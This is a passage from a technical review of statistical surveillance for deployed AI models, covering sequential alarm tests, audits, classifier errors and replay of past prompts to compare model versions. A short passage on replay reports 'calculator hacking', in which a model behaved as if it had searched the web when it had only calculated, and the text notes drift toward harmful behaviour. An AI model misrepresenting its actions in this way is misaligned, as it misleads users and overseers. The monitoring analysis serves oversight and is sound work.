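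Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from past runs with known results. If the ratio were exact, a threshold of 1/α would limit false alarms. Because it is an estimate, they take a separate set of successful runs, calculate the ratio's maximum in each, and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. With their settings, limiting false alarms to 5% requires at least 116 successful runs for this step.

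Tests of the method covered six sets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions. On HotpotQA, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, it caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's score directly as a probability caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones, well above the limit. On the MATH problem set, with a limit of 30%, the method stopped failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

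Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, propose a simpler rule, flagging a run as soon as the verifier's safety score drops below a fixed threshold. The null hypothesis is that the run is safe or correct. They set the threshold using past runs with known results. With 99 safe runs and a 5% limit, for example, they would choose the highest threshold that flags at most four of them. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average, and a stricter version does so with high probability.

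Schirmer and colleagues tested their rule on MATH, on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and on a set of harmful single replies. The false-alarm rates stayed within their limits. On MATH, the rule flagged incorrect solutions about halfway through. E-valuator caught more of them, but later. The delay is measured only on the runs each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late in a run can look slower even if it is no slower on the easy ones.

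The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. With a verifier trained for the task, the rule caught nearly all of the harmful single replies. No method caught as many as 80% on the conversations, where the verifier was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. For one model on MATH, replacing the verifier with the model's own token probabilities reduced the share of errors caught from over 90% to about 50%, at a false-alarm limit near 30%.

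The two papers report different results for a fixed threshold. Schirmer and colleagues found that the stricter version of their rule caught about as many errors on MATH as a comparable version of E-valuator. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a similar rule caught only 36% of failing runs on HotpotQA. But it stopped only 12% of successful runs, well below the 40% limit. The verifier in that test wrote its probabilities as text. If it mostly wrote a few round numbers, there may have been no threshold that came close to the limit.

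Both methods assume that new runs resemble the past runs used to set the threshold. The false-alarm limit may no longer hold if the developer updates the model or people begin to use it differently, which are the changes a surveillance system has to detect.

### Audits

Auditors of AI systems often examine only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one in light of the results so far. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, so Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed a betting test that does. It has two null hypotheses, of which at most one can be true:

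- **The model's null:** every group that makes up at least 5% of inputs has an average score of at least q, such as 83% accuracy. Rejecting it means that the audit has found a weakness.
- **The auditor's null:** within a budget of m cases, the auditor's strategy will settle on a group that scores below q. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

The simplest statistic for testing the model's null hypothesis is Wald's likelihood ratio, which compares a lower accuracy, q − δ, with q. With q = 0.83 and δ = 0.2, each wrong answer multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.18 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.76. The test signals when her wealth reaches 20 times its starting value, which limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%. It signals after four cases if the first four answers are all wrong. In a group with 58% accuracy, it takes about 18 cases if right and wrong answers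 occur at their average rates. More elaborate versions estimate the accuracy as the audit proceeds, or allow for an initial period in which the auditor is still searching.

The auditor's null hypothesis takes longer to reject. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, no valid test can pass a good system with probability greater than alpha, because the auditor might still find a weak group with the last case in the budget.

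In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues added errors to a simulated system's answers to science questions. An auditor who knew where the errors were could show the weakness after checking 15 to 25 cases. They also audited a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the worst of the 28 categories. An automated auditor that wasn't told the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

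Whether a system passes an audit depends on the auditor's skill as well as on the system. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had weaknesses. An auditor can show that a system has no weaknesses only if the auditor is certain to eventually find any that exist.

This kind of audit can't replace surveillance, because deliberately difficult cases can't be used to measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. It is also a poor way to find rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and all the harmful ones fall in a group that makes up 5% of use, 99.8% of that group's conversations are still harmless.

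### Dependent conversations and late outcomes

Most of these methods assume that cases are independent, or at least that their order does not matter. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed language models do not produce such data. Users adapt their prompts to earlier answers, tools return results that affect the next step, and developers change the model, its sources or its rules for refusing requests.

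Xie therefore proposes treating each interaction as a prompt, a response and any later feedback, each of which may depend on everything before it. The analyst reduces each interaction to a score, such as whether the answer was unsafe, and looks for a change in how the scores behave given their history. After a signal, the operator may review the system, suspend a feature or return to a safer version. The operator may also have to re-establish any earlier guarantees about the model's reliability.

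Dependence does not by itself invalidate a betting test, because each bet only has to be fair given the past. But to set fair odds, the analyst must know the probability of harm in the next interaction given that history, not just the average rate. Xie's paper offers no general way to estimate this probability and has no experiments.

The true outcome may also take months to arrive. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) proposes a score for judging whether the available evidence is still good enough to support decisions. The score is a weighted average of how complete, recent, reliable and representative the evidence is, each rated from 0 to 1. If completeness or reliability falls below a set minimum, the whole score falls in proportion. A score below 0.5 means the evidence is inadequate.

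Solozobov tested indirect measures, such as shifts in the inputs, on about 590,000 card transactions, hiding the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. The measures detected every change that affected the inputs but missed changes in which the same kinds of transactions became more likely to be fraudulent. No method without labels can detect such a change if the inputs look the same.

After 60 days, the score was 0.242 when fraud patterns had changed in this way and 0.418 when nothing had changed. Both are below 0.5, so a low score is not evidence of harm. An operator without labels would presumably not have known that reliability had fallen, and so would have seen a score closer to 0.418 in both cases. The score is mainly useful as a warning that there may be few signals because there is little data. It has no set limit on false alarms, because Solozobov compares it with fixed thresholds every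 day and leaves sequential tests to future work.

### Legal duties and use in practice

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they reach the market. According to Solozobov, the monitoring system must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but the rules do not specify what evidence is sufficient. Providers therefore appear free to choose their statistical method.

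The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Because Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, its monitoring duty will probably start to apply in practice on those dates.

The experiments on deployments, single runs and audits all used benchmarks, public datasets or existing records rather than live traffic. They do not show whether any language model developer uses a sequential alarm rule on its own service. Netflix runs sequential tests on live traffic, but to detect software faults rather than harm from an AI model.

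## Detection delay and false alarms for a deployed AI model

A worked case can show how long a sequential test might take to notice that an AI model has become more harmful. Its inputs are all assumptions:

- One conversation in a million contains a harmful output, and the operator knows this rate exactly.
- An update doubles the rate at once, and the rate then stays constant.
- The service has 100 million conversations a day, and they are independent of one another.

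Suppose people review 100,000 randomly chosen conversations a day and make no mistakes. The expected count then grows by 0.1 a day, so a MaxSPRT with T = 20 lasts up to 200 days. If the risk doubles, the test misses the increase about 8% of the time and otherwise signals after about 70 days on average, based on the power and times to signal that Kulldorff and Silva calculated. At two minutes per conversation, the reviews would require more than 400 people working eight hours a day.

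If a perfect classifier screens all 100 million conversations, the expected count grows by 100 a day. A test with T = 200 then takes about 2.3 hours on average to signal and almost never misses the increase. The update causes 100 extra harmful conversations a day across the service, so about ten occur before the signal with full screening, compared with about 7,000 with the reviewed sample.

The sample's second weakness is that the operator would need a long time to estimate the old rate from it. By the earlier rule of thumb, a Poisson test with T = 20 needs at least 100 past cases, which would take almost three years to collect at one case every ten days. With full screening, the operator would need only ten days to collect the 1,000 cases required for T = 200.

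### Classifier errors

Real classifiers make mistakes. Assume that this one flags 90% of harmful conversations and one in 10,000 harmless ones. Before the update, it raises 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones a day, so less than 1% of its flags are correct. After the update, the correct flags double to 180 but the number of false ones stays about the same. The daily total therefore rises by only 0.9%, from 10,090 to 10,180, while chance alone changes it by about 100 from day to day.

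If flags arrive at their average rates, with a per day before the update and b per day after it, the LLR grows each day by

b × ln(b/a) − (b − a)

This is 38.6 a day with perfect screening and 0.40 a day with the imperfect classifier. The next table shows how the number of false flags affects the data needed, with sensitivity (the share of harmful conversations flagged) held at 90%.

| False flags per million harmless conversations | Flags a day before the update | Flags a day after | Data needed, compared with perfect screening |
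| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 | 180 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 190 | 280 | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 1,090 | 1,180 | 11 times |
| 100 | 10,090 | 10,180 | 97 times |

The true delay in the last row is slightly greater, because a longer test needs a higher critical value. The way the published values rise with T suggests a critical value of about 4.9 here. The test then signals after about 12 days instead of 2.3 hours. If the same classifier screened only 100,000 conversations a day, the signal would take more than 30 years.

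When false flags dominate, the daily growth of the LLR is close to (b − a)²/2a. Halving the false flags therefore halves the delay, while raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% shortens it by only 19%. Halving the base rate of the harm makes the delay four times as long.

How quickly a definition produces a signal depends on both the share of cases it catches and the share of its flags that are correct. This explains the apparent conflict between the result above and *Minimizing signal detection time in postmarket sequential analysis* (2014), which simulated database surveillance of a vaccine. For rare outcomes, it found that broad definitions that caught most cases but included many false ones led to earlier signals than narrow definitions did. A definition that catches 90% of cases and is right half the time is faster than one that catches 40% and is right 90% of the time. But when only one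 flag in 112 is correct, false flags delay detection far more than missed cases do. A narrow classifier that caught only 20% of harmful conversations, with half its flags correct, would need about a tenth as much data as the sensitive one.

Errors in automatic labelling can also make a signal come earlier or later. In *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing*, researchers used software to find complaints of pain in reports about pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, and then simulated 1,000 datasets with plausible labelling errors. The MaxSPRT signalled in all of them, but earlier than in the original data in 21.2% and later in 16.6%. Two other methods signalled later in fewer than 2%.

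### Human review of flagged conversations

If people check every flag and keep only the real cases, the expected count is 90 a day and the relative risk is 2 again. The test then signals after about 2.6 hours, plus the time needed for review. At two minutes per flag, the review takes about 42 people. Reading the random sample took 70 days and needed ten times as many people. A classifier that is nearly useless for counting harm can therefore still be very good at selecting what people should read.

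Reviewers can also check only a random tenth of the flags, which takes four people and gives a signal after about 26 hours. With the narrow classifier, there are only 40 flags a day to check, and the signal comes after about half a day. However, the update may add a kind of harm that the narrow classifier doesn't detect.

If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the false flags, they add 100 false cases a day to the 90 real ones. The detection delay then roughly doubles, as in the table's row for one false flag per million.

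*Quantitative Bias Analysis Methodology Development* (Gopalakrishnan, Lash and colleagues, 2017) describes how to correct counts without checking every case. In its hypothetical study, insurance records show 40 outcomes among 1,000 exposed people and 20 among 1,000 unexposed people, a relative risk of 2.00. Reviewers read the charts of ten cases from each group and confirm nine of the exposed cases and eight of the unexposed ones. Applying these proportions to the full counts gives 36 and 16 outcomes, which raises the relative risk to 2.25.

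They recommend sampling equal numbers of charts from the two groups and stopping the review once the remaining charts are unlikely to change the conclusion. The result has to account for uncertainty in the share of charts confirmed in each group. When reviewers had confirmed four out of five charts in each group, the 95% interval for the relative risk ran from 0.97 to 4.46, compared with 1.18 to 3.40 before any correction.

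An AI operator could sample flags from before and after the update in the same way, but in the worked case the confirmed share rises only from 0.9% to 1.8%. If reviewers checked 1,000 flags from each period, they would confirm about nine from before the update and 18 from after it, which is weak evidence of a difference. Larger samples are practical here, and the operator could keep adding flags under a sequential test.

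### Many harms and many releases

An operator would monitor more than one harm. If it tests for 200 separate harms at 5% each, a harmless update produces ten false alarms on average. False alarms also accumulate across releases. If a company releases 12 harmless updates a year and runs a fresh, independent 5% test for a single harm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Testing for all 200 harms after each release would produce about 120 false alarms a year, or one every three days.

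Monthly releases also cut each test short, because the reviewed sample would accumulate only three expected events before the next update. Kulldorff and Silva give the power to detect a doubled risk as 0.255 when the test ends at two expected events (T = 2) and 0.447 when it ends at five (T = 5), so the test would miss most doublings. Carrying the count over between releases gives more data but mixes the new version's record with the old one's.

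A shared error budget divides one 5% limit among all the tests. The table uses the mixture test, which signals when its value reaches 1/α. The table also assumes that every harm has a base rate of one per million and that the operator counts only real cases.

| Tests sharing the 5% | Threshold | Expected events to signal a doubling | Delay, all conversations screened | Delay, 100,000 reviewed a day |
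| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 2.4 hours | 100 days |
| 200 | 4,000 | 25 | 6 hours | 250 days |
| 2,400 | 48,000 | 32 | 7.6 hours | 320 days |

With full screening, limiting the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, across 200 harms and 12 releases, adds about five hours to the detection delay. With the reviewed sample, the same limit adds seven months, so the next release arrives long before the test can signal.

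The shares can be unequal. Giving half the budget for one release to the ten most serious harms would reduce their delay from 25 expected events to 19, while raising the delay for the other 190 harms to only 27.

### A tree of AI harms

A group of related AI harms can signal when no single harm in it does, as with rosiglitazone and heart disease. Suppose the 200 harms are the leaves of a tree, with 30 broader branches above them. One branch covers self-harm and has five leaves, such as encouraging self-harm or discouraging someone from seeking help. Each leaf has four expected events and eight observed ones.

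The probability of eight or more events in a leaf by chance is 5.1%, so no leaf would signal even in an uncorrected 5% test. The branch has 40 events against 20 expected, which would happen by chance about once in 19,000 times. Even after a Bonferroni correction for all 230 leaves and branches, the p-value is 0.012. These figures are for a single look. The branch loses its advantage if only one of the five harms doubles, because it then has 24 events against 20 expected.

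A tree also reduces the damage from wrong labels. If a classifier confuses two kinds of self-harm, the leaf counts are wrong but the branch count is still right.

MIT's *incident view* already provides categories for reported incidents, using a language model to classify reports from the public AI Incident Database by possible cause and by severity across ten categories of harm. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), such models occasionally invent details and tend to give ratings within a narrow range, so a tree based on types of harm would be safer than one based on severity scores.

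There seems to be no published example of a tree-based scan of AI outputs or incident reports. Li and colleagues list no applications to AI in their review of 44 studies, but they searched medical databases, which would miss most computer science research.

Some related methods search AI systems for groups with unusual results. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) uses a scan statistic to find subgroups in which a classifier's predicted probabilities are wrong. Its null hypothesis is that the predicted odds are correct in every subgroup, and it maximises a likelihood score over possible subgroups, much as a tree scan does over branches. *Divisi* (2025) examines about 145,000 language-model responses to 38,000 prompts to find kinds of prompt that led to unsafe answers. Many of the most consistently unsafe groups concerned specific crimes, such as money laundering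 and cyberattacks. Both methods group the inputs in a fixed dataset, whereas surveillance would have to group the harms and repeat the search as data arrive.

### Harms too severe to count

Kulldorff and Silva consider it inappropriate to signal after a single event when a product is already on the market. That is sensible for seizures or rashes, but not for every AI harm. If a model gave someone working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, nobody would wait for three more cases before acting.

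For the gravest harms, acting on every confirmed case is a better rule than using the MaxSPRT, which isn't designed for this. In the worked case, with T = 20, a single event causes a signal only if it occurs within the first 9,900 conversations. When every confirmed case leads to action, the false-alarm rate depends on how carefully reviewers confirm cases, not on alpha.

A clean record still puts an upper limit on the event rate. If there are no events in n conversations, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. Seventy days of perfect review at 100,000 conversations a day gives n = 7 million. If that sample contained no events, the limit would be 0.43 per million, or 43 cases a day across the whole service. Thirty clean days of full screening at 90% sensitivity, with every flag reviewed, would lower the limit to about one case every nine days. Even that may be too many for a harm of this kind,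 so the operator has to rely mainly on prevention.

### Harms outside the usage data

A test cannot count harms that never appear in the operator's records. A person may act on bad advice weeks after the conversation, or a flaw in generated code may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Even more harms can be missed with freely downloadable models, because users run them on their own computers and the developer has no logs.

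*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses tools for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Users copied these tools thousands of times before any authority could act. Nobody counts how often people use the tools or has a way to recall them.

For such harms, the main evidence is incident reports, usually from the news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a raw count of reports depends on how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often use causes harm. If reports double, any of the three may have doubled.

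Abraham and colleagues tested how much a statistical method can recover from such reports. They compared 75 self-driving car incidents from the AI Incident Database with the crash reports that California requires companies to file within ten days. Using each source separately, they sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. A search for abrupt changes found three in the database and five in the mandatory reports, and only two coincided.

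The incidents entered the database an average of 170 days after they happened, so even a test that detected a problem instantly from the data would have come too late for most decisions. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts have to interpret the reports using what they know about where companies have deployed the cars. *A pragmatic classification framework*, however, finds that imperfect public data can still support a meaningful analysis. It estimates trends in harm and in use separately, and applies this approach to conversational AI and self-harm. The comparison with mandatory reports is stronger evidence because it checks the method against an outside record, though findings about self-driving cars may not apply well to chatbots.

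### Choosing alpha from the costs

The usual alpha of 5% is a convention, and alpha can instead be set from the relative costs of missed and false alerts. Gagne, Walker and colleagues (2012), in *An event-based approach for comparing the performance of methods*, argue that a comparison of alerting methods should consider these costs along with accuracy and speed.

Let q be the probability that an update doubles the rate of harm, H the cost of one harmful conversation, F the cost of a false alarm, and w the share of conversations that the test covers. With Wald's statistic for a doubled risk, a signal takes about ln(1/α)/0.386 expected events. Each expected event of delay means one extra harmful conversation among those covered, and 1/w in the whole service. The expected cost of a test is therefore

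(1 − q) × α × F + q × (H/w) × ln(1/α)/0.386

It is lowest when

α = 2.6 × [q/(1 − q)] × H/(w × F)

Suppose one update in ten doubles the harm, and needlessly withdrawing an update is as bad as 1,000 harmful conversations. The next table gives the results, with losses measured in harmful conversations.

| Conversations covered | Best alpha | Expected cost at the best alpha | Expected cost at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
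| All | 0.03% | 2.4 | 46 |
| One in 1,000 | 29% | 580 | 820 |

An operator with little data should accept many more false alarms than one with plenty. With full screening, strong evidence arrives within hours, so there is little reason to act on weak evidence. With a small sample, thousands of injuries occur while the operator waits for strong evidence. The formula is only a guide because q is a guess, the harm may more than double, and the calculation ignores tests that end without a signal.

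F depends on what the operator does after a signal. Zhang and colleagues note that an alarm may lead to retraining or replacing the model, which is expensive. Returning to the previous version for a few days usually costs much less. If this reduces F to a tenth of its value, the best alpha is ten times as high. Drug regulators seldom have this option because drugs rarely have an earlier version to return to.

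An operator can also set different thresholds for different responses. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* recommends this kind of approach for climate-related health risks, where more false alarms are acceptable for a cheap step, such as checking that laboratories are ready, than for a large deployment of staff. For an AI model, a mixture value of 5 might prompt extra review of flagged conversations, while withdrawal might require 4,000. Raising the threshold for the costly step can be worthwhile. In simulations of disease monitoring through wastewater, *Optimal sampling frequency and site selection for wastewater and environmental surveillance* found that false positives led to unnecessary shutdowns, and that a different detection threshold could offset their cost.

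Delay and false alarms often harm different people. A company loses revenue if it withdraws an update, while its users and others suffer most of the harm if it waits. If the company counts F in full but only part of H, the formula gives too small an alpha, and signals come too late. An outside body could correct for this by setting H or by requiring a minimum alpha for serious harms.

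## Confounding and dependence in AI usage data

In real usage, the measured rate of harm can rise for reasons other than an update, such as a change in who uses the model or in how the operator counts harmful conversations. Conversations are also not independent, since one person can account for hundreds of harmful ones. The worked case included neither problem.

### What can raise the measured rate

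Several changes can raise the measured rate of harm even if the model would still give the same answers to the same prompts:

- The mix of users shifts, for example after a launch in a new country. Suppose role-play makes up 5% of conversations and has eight harmful ones per million, while the rest have 0.63, so the overall rate is one per million. If role-play grows to 6.4% of use, the overall rate rises by 10%.
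- A new feature, such as voice, encourages longer conversations. If each has 10% more replies and the risk per reply stays constant, the rate per conversation rises by about 10%.
- A news story about a harmful answer leads people to try to get the same answer themselves.
- A more visible "report" button brings in more complaints.
- The operator updates the classifier that flags harmful conversations.

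A shift in prompts can change the measured rate of misbehaviour by much more than 10%. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from the period of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and then on prompts from its own period, keeping everything else the same. In the worst category, the two rates differed by a factor of about 2.5. Chance may explain part of this difference, because the rarest categories had only a few cases per 100,000 replies.

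### Why more data makes the problem worse

With 100 expected events a day and a 10% rise from user mix alone, the LLR grows by 100 × (1.1 × ln 1.1 − 0.1), or 0.48 a day. On the average path, it crosses the critical value for T = 1,000 (4.325) and raises a false alarm in about nine days. A 20% rise takes just over two days. With the reviewed sample of 100,000 conversations a day, a 10% rise would take 24 years to cause this false alarm, but only because the sample is too small to detect much at all.

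A simple partial remedy is to tolerate a small excess, as the Korean vaccine study did. If the null hypothesis is RR ≤ 1.25, a 10% shift no longer matters, and the average time to detect a doubling rises only from 2.7 hours to 5.5. But the test would also miss a real 20% increase, which at this volume means 20 more harmful conversations a day.

### When the classifier changes

A tolerance for the overall rate doesn't protect against every classifier update. In the worked case, the imperfect classifier raised about 10,090 flags a day, nearly all of them false. If a new version flags 1.1 harmless conversations in 10,000 instead of one, it raises about 1,000 more flags a day. A MaxSPRT on the flags would signal within three hours, although it needed 12 days to detect a real doubling of harm. A tolerance of 25% would prevent this false alarm but also hide the real doubling, which raises the number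 of flags by only 0.9%.

The operator can keep the old classifier running until the test ends, or run the new one on stored conversations and recalculate the old rate. Williams and colleagues recalculated some earlier results for GPT-5 this way after OpenAI's automatic graders changed.

A classifier can also change without the operator's knowledge if it is a language model that another company hosts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) recorded next-token probabilities from 189 hosted language-model services every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services, and 34 of the changes involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. Two providers declined to give details, so the changes remain unconfirmed. An operator can check for such changes by having the classifier score the same labelled conversations every day.

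Even an unchanged classifier may treat two versions of the model differently. If the new version writes longer answers, for example, the classifier may flag them more often because they contain more text. The operator therefore needs some human labels for each version. The operator could then apply Zhang and colleagues' method, which corrects a judge model with human labels, to each version.

### Medical comparators and their AI counterparts

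| Comparator for the new version | Medical counterpart | What it removes | What can still mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The previous version's history | Historical rate | Little, beyond the characteristics adjusted for | Anything else that changed over time |
| Users randomly kept on the previous version | Control group in a randomised trial | Differences between users, and changes common to both groups | Users who influence one another; version-dependent classifier errors |
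| The same account before and after the update | Self-controlled design | Lasting differences between users | Anything else that changed at the same time; accounts that join or leave |
| The same prompts given to both versions | No close counterpart | Differences in prompts | What users would have asked next; unrealistic replay conditions |

#### The previous version's history

The model may have changed during the period a historical rate covers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, lower numerical precision, new system prompts and requests sent to misconfigured servers among the things that can change a deployed model's output. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next. They caution that OpenAI updated system prompts during these periods, so some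 of the variation may reflect real changes in behaviour.

A model's behaviour can change while its API name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

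Smaller differences may be chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, also asked single versions the same questions twice and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and interprets this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change, but one failed test is weak evidence of such a change.

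#### The same account before and after

Self-controlled vaccine studies can separate the effect of a vaccine from that of the season because people receive vaccines on many different dates. The design suits AI updates less well, because an update often reaches everyone at about the same time, and the comparison then can't separate its effect from that of a news story in the same week. Releasing the update to different accounts on different dates would let analysts separate the two.

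New accounts have no earlier period to compare, so the method misses any harm to people whom the update attracted. Bans can also bias the comparison. If the operator bans accounts after a harmful conversation, the most harmful users disappear over time, and the later period looks safer. If analysts include only accounts active in both periods, they exclude users banned before the update, and the earlier period looks safer instead.

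### Randomly assigning users to versions

A random comparison group is much easier to set up for software than for medicines. Withholding a recommended vaccine from people at random is hard to justify, and a trial has to recruit volunteers and follow them for months. An AI operator can automatically assign accounts at random to two versions of a model, run both at once and record harm the same way for each.

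Lindon and colleagues describe two such comparisons for Netflix's app. The sequential test took 11 seconds to detect a fault that stopped some videos from playing, and 65 seconds to detect slower starts. Netflix's earlier method, designed for a single analysis, would have taken at least 30 minutes. These results don't carry over directly to rare harms, because Netflix receives a huge number of playback records every second.

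Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, explain why changes in usage matter less with random assignment. If a share s of traffic goes to the new version and that version multiplies the rate of harm by R, the probability that the next harmful conversation comes from the new version is

sR / (sR + 1 − s)

A news story that triples harmful requests in both groups produces more events but doesn't change the probability that a given event comes from the updated group, because the overall rate cancels out. With equal groups, this probability is 1/2 if the update is harmless and 2/3 if it doubles the risk.

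The next table applies this to the worked case with perfect screening of all conversations. It uses Wald's statistic for a doubled risk with a threshold of 20, and events arrive at their average rates.

| Share of traffic on the new version | Time to signal | Extra harmful conversations before the signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7.9 days | 8 |
| 10% | 21 hours | 9 |
| 50% | 8.5 hours | 18 |
| 90% | 26 hours | 96 |
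| 99% | 9.8 days | 970 |

Releasing the update to a small share of users first takes longer but harms few people. Keeping only 1% of users on the old version is much worse, because the comparison group then has only one harmful conversation a day. Users must also be assigned to the groups at random, since volunteers for an early release, or users in one country, may differ from everyone else.

The operator should check that the groups have the intended sizes. Lindon and Malek cite an experiment that accidentally removed users from one group, with a probability that depended on their outcomes. Such errors often show up in the totals. If a 50–50 split of ten million accounts puts 5,010,000 in one group, that group is more than six standard deviations above its expected size. With Lindon and Malek's test, the operator can run this check continuously instead of waiting until the experiment ends.

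#### What random assignment misses

Users on different versions can influence one another. Suppose someone discovers that the new version responds to a harmful prompt and posts the prompt online. People on the old version then try it, and it sometimes works. If the new version's rate rises from one per million to two, and the old version's rises to 1.5, the apparent relative risk is only 1.33.

Users also adapt to a more capable model and may bring it riskier tasks. Under random assignment, the resulting harm correctly counts as an effect of the release, but a two-week test ends before most of this adaptation happens. Harm from long conversations is also delayed if it builds up over months, as it might when someone comes to depend on a chatbot. If a conversation begins on one version and continues on another, it isn't clear which version caused any harm.

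A comparison between two groups cannot detect a fault that affects both equally. If the operator changes a system prompt that both versions use and the rate doubles in both groups, the comparison shows no difference. The operator therefore still needs to monitor the total rate.

### Replaying the same prompts

Williams and colleagues take a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, remove everything after it, and have a new model version write the next reply. OpenAI uses this replay to predict how a model will behave before release, but it can also help explain a rise in harm afterwards. In ChatGPT, disallowed sexual content rose from 88.7 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 110.2 with GPT-5.4. In the replay, the rate fell from 100.3 to 92.1, a difference small enough to be chance. An analyst using a historical comparator would have attributed the increase in ChatGPT to the new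 model, although at least some of it may have come from changes in what users asked.

Replay can give wrong estimates. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web ("calculator hacking") 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live service. Replaying prompts to both versions of a model through the same system cancels some of these errors, but if the replay system makes a behaviour almost impossible, the comparison will miss any difference between the versions.

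OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the rates predicted by replay were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the real ones. That is useful for finding large changes. But for GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming the previous model's rate. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories.

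*RADE* (2026) proposes a simpler statistic, the share of prompts to which two versions give different types of response, such as an answer or a refusal. The statistic can't detect a harmful change in what the answers say if both versions answer. It needs a baseline because the same version often gives different types of response to the same prompt. The operator can measure this baseline by replaying every prompt to the old version twice.

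Replay needs many prompts to measure rare harms. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In the worked case, detecting a rise from one to two per million would take about 18 million replayed prompts for each version.

Replaying only the prompts that led to harm before saves money, but it can make a new model version look safer when nothing has changed. If each of these prompts has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, only about a tenth will do so again, even with the same model. For a fair comparison, the operator would have to replay them to both versions, and would still miss prompts that are harmful only with the new one.

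Finally, the replay covers only one reply in each conversation. The earlier replies came from the old version, so the method can't show how a long conversation with the new version would have gone. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

### Negative controls for AI

Empirical calibration, which corrected the H1N1 tests, needs negative controls. An operator who updates how a model responds to self-harm might use flags for insults or counterfeit goods as controls. But training a model for one purpose can change its behaviour elsewhere. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the measured rates of 11 of the 20 misbehaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay can help check a proposed control. If both versions produce the flagged behaviour equally often on the same prompts, the update probably doesn't affect it.

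Even a valid control may not have the same bias as the count of the harm of interest. An influx of teenagers could raise insults by 30% and self-harm conversations by 5%. A news story about self-harm would raise the self-harm count but not the insult count. A classifier update would affect both counts if one classifier covers every topic, but perhaps not if each topic has its own classifier, as in Williams and colleagues' study.

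Two other kinds of control may work better. One is the rate of risky requests in the first message of a conversation. Users write this message before they see a reply, so a new model version can't affect it until they have learned how that version behaves. If risky first messages about self-harm rise by 10%, the users or their reasons for using the model have probably changed. But this control doesn't reveal errors in how the classifier labels the model's answers.

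The other is a set of dummy release dates. The operator repeats the before-and-after comparison for weeks in which nothing changed, using the same harm and the same classifier. If the log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1, a 10% rise is less than one standard deviation and doesn't justify a signal, whereas a doubling is almost seven. These comparisons share most of the ordinary bias of the real one, but not the effects of the publicity and new users that a real release attracts.

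### When one user causes hundreds of events

Poisson thresholds assume that events occur independently. Suppose on an average day 80 people each have one harmful conversation, and about once every ten days someone runs a script that produces 200 more. The daily count averages 100, but its variance is 80 + 0.1 × 200², or 4,080, instead of the 100 it would be under a Poisson distribution.

A MaxSPRT with T = 1,000 lasts ten days. If one script runs at the end of day five, the count is 5 × 80 + 200 = 600, compared with 500 expected. The LLR is −100 + 600 × ln 1.2, or 9.4, more than twice the critical value. A single script is enough to cause a false alarm if it runs in roughly the first six days, and the probability that one does is 46%. Two scripts later in the period can also cause a false alarm, which brings the total probability to about 50%, compared with the nominal 5%.

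Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because all 200 events come from one account and so fall in the same group. A test that treats them as independent would produce apparently overwhelming evidence against whichever version the script used.

#### Counting users

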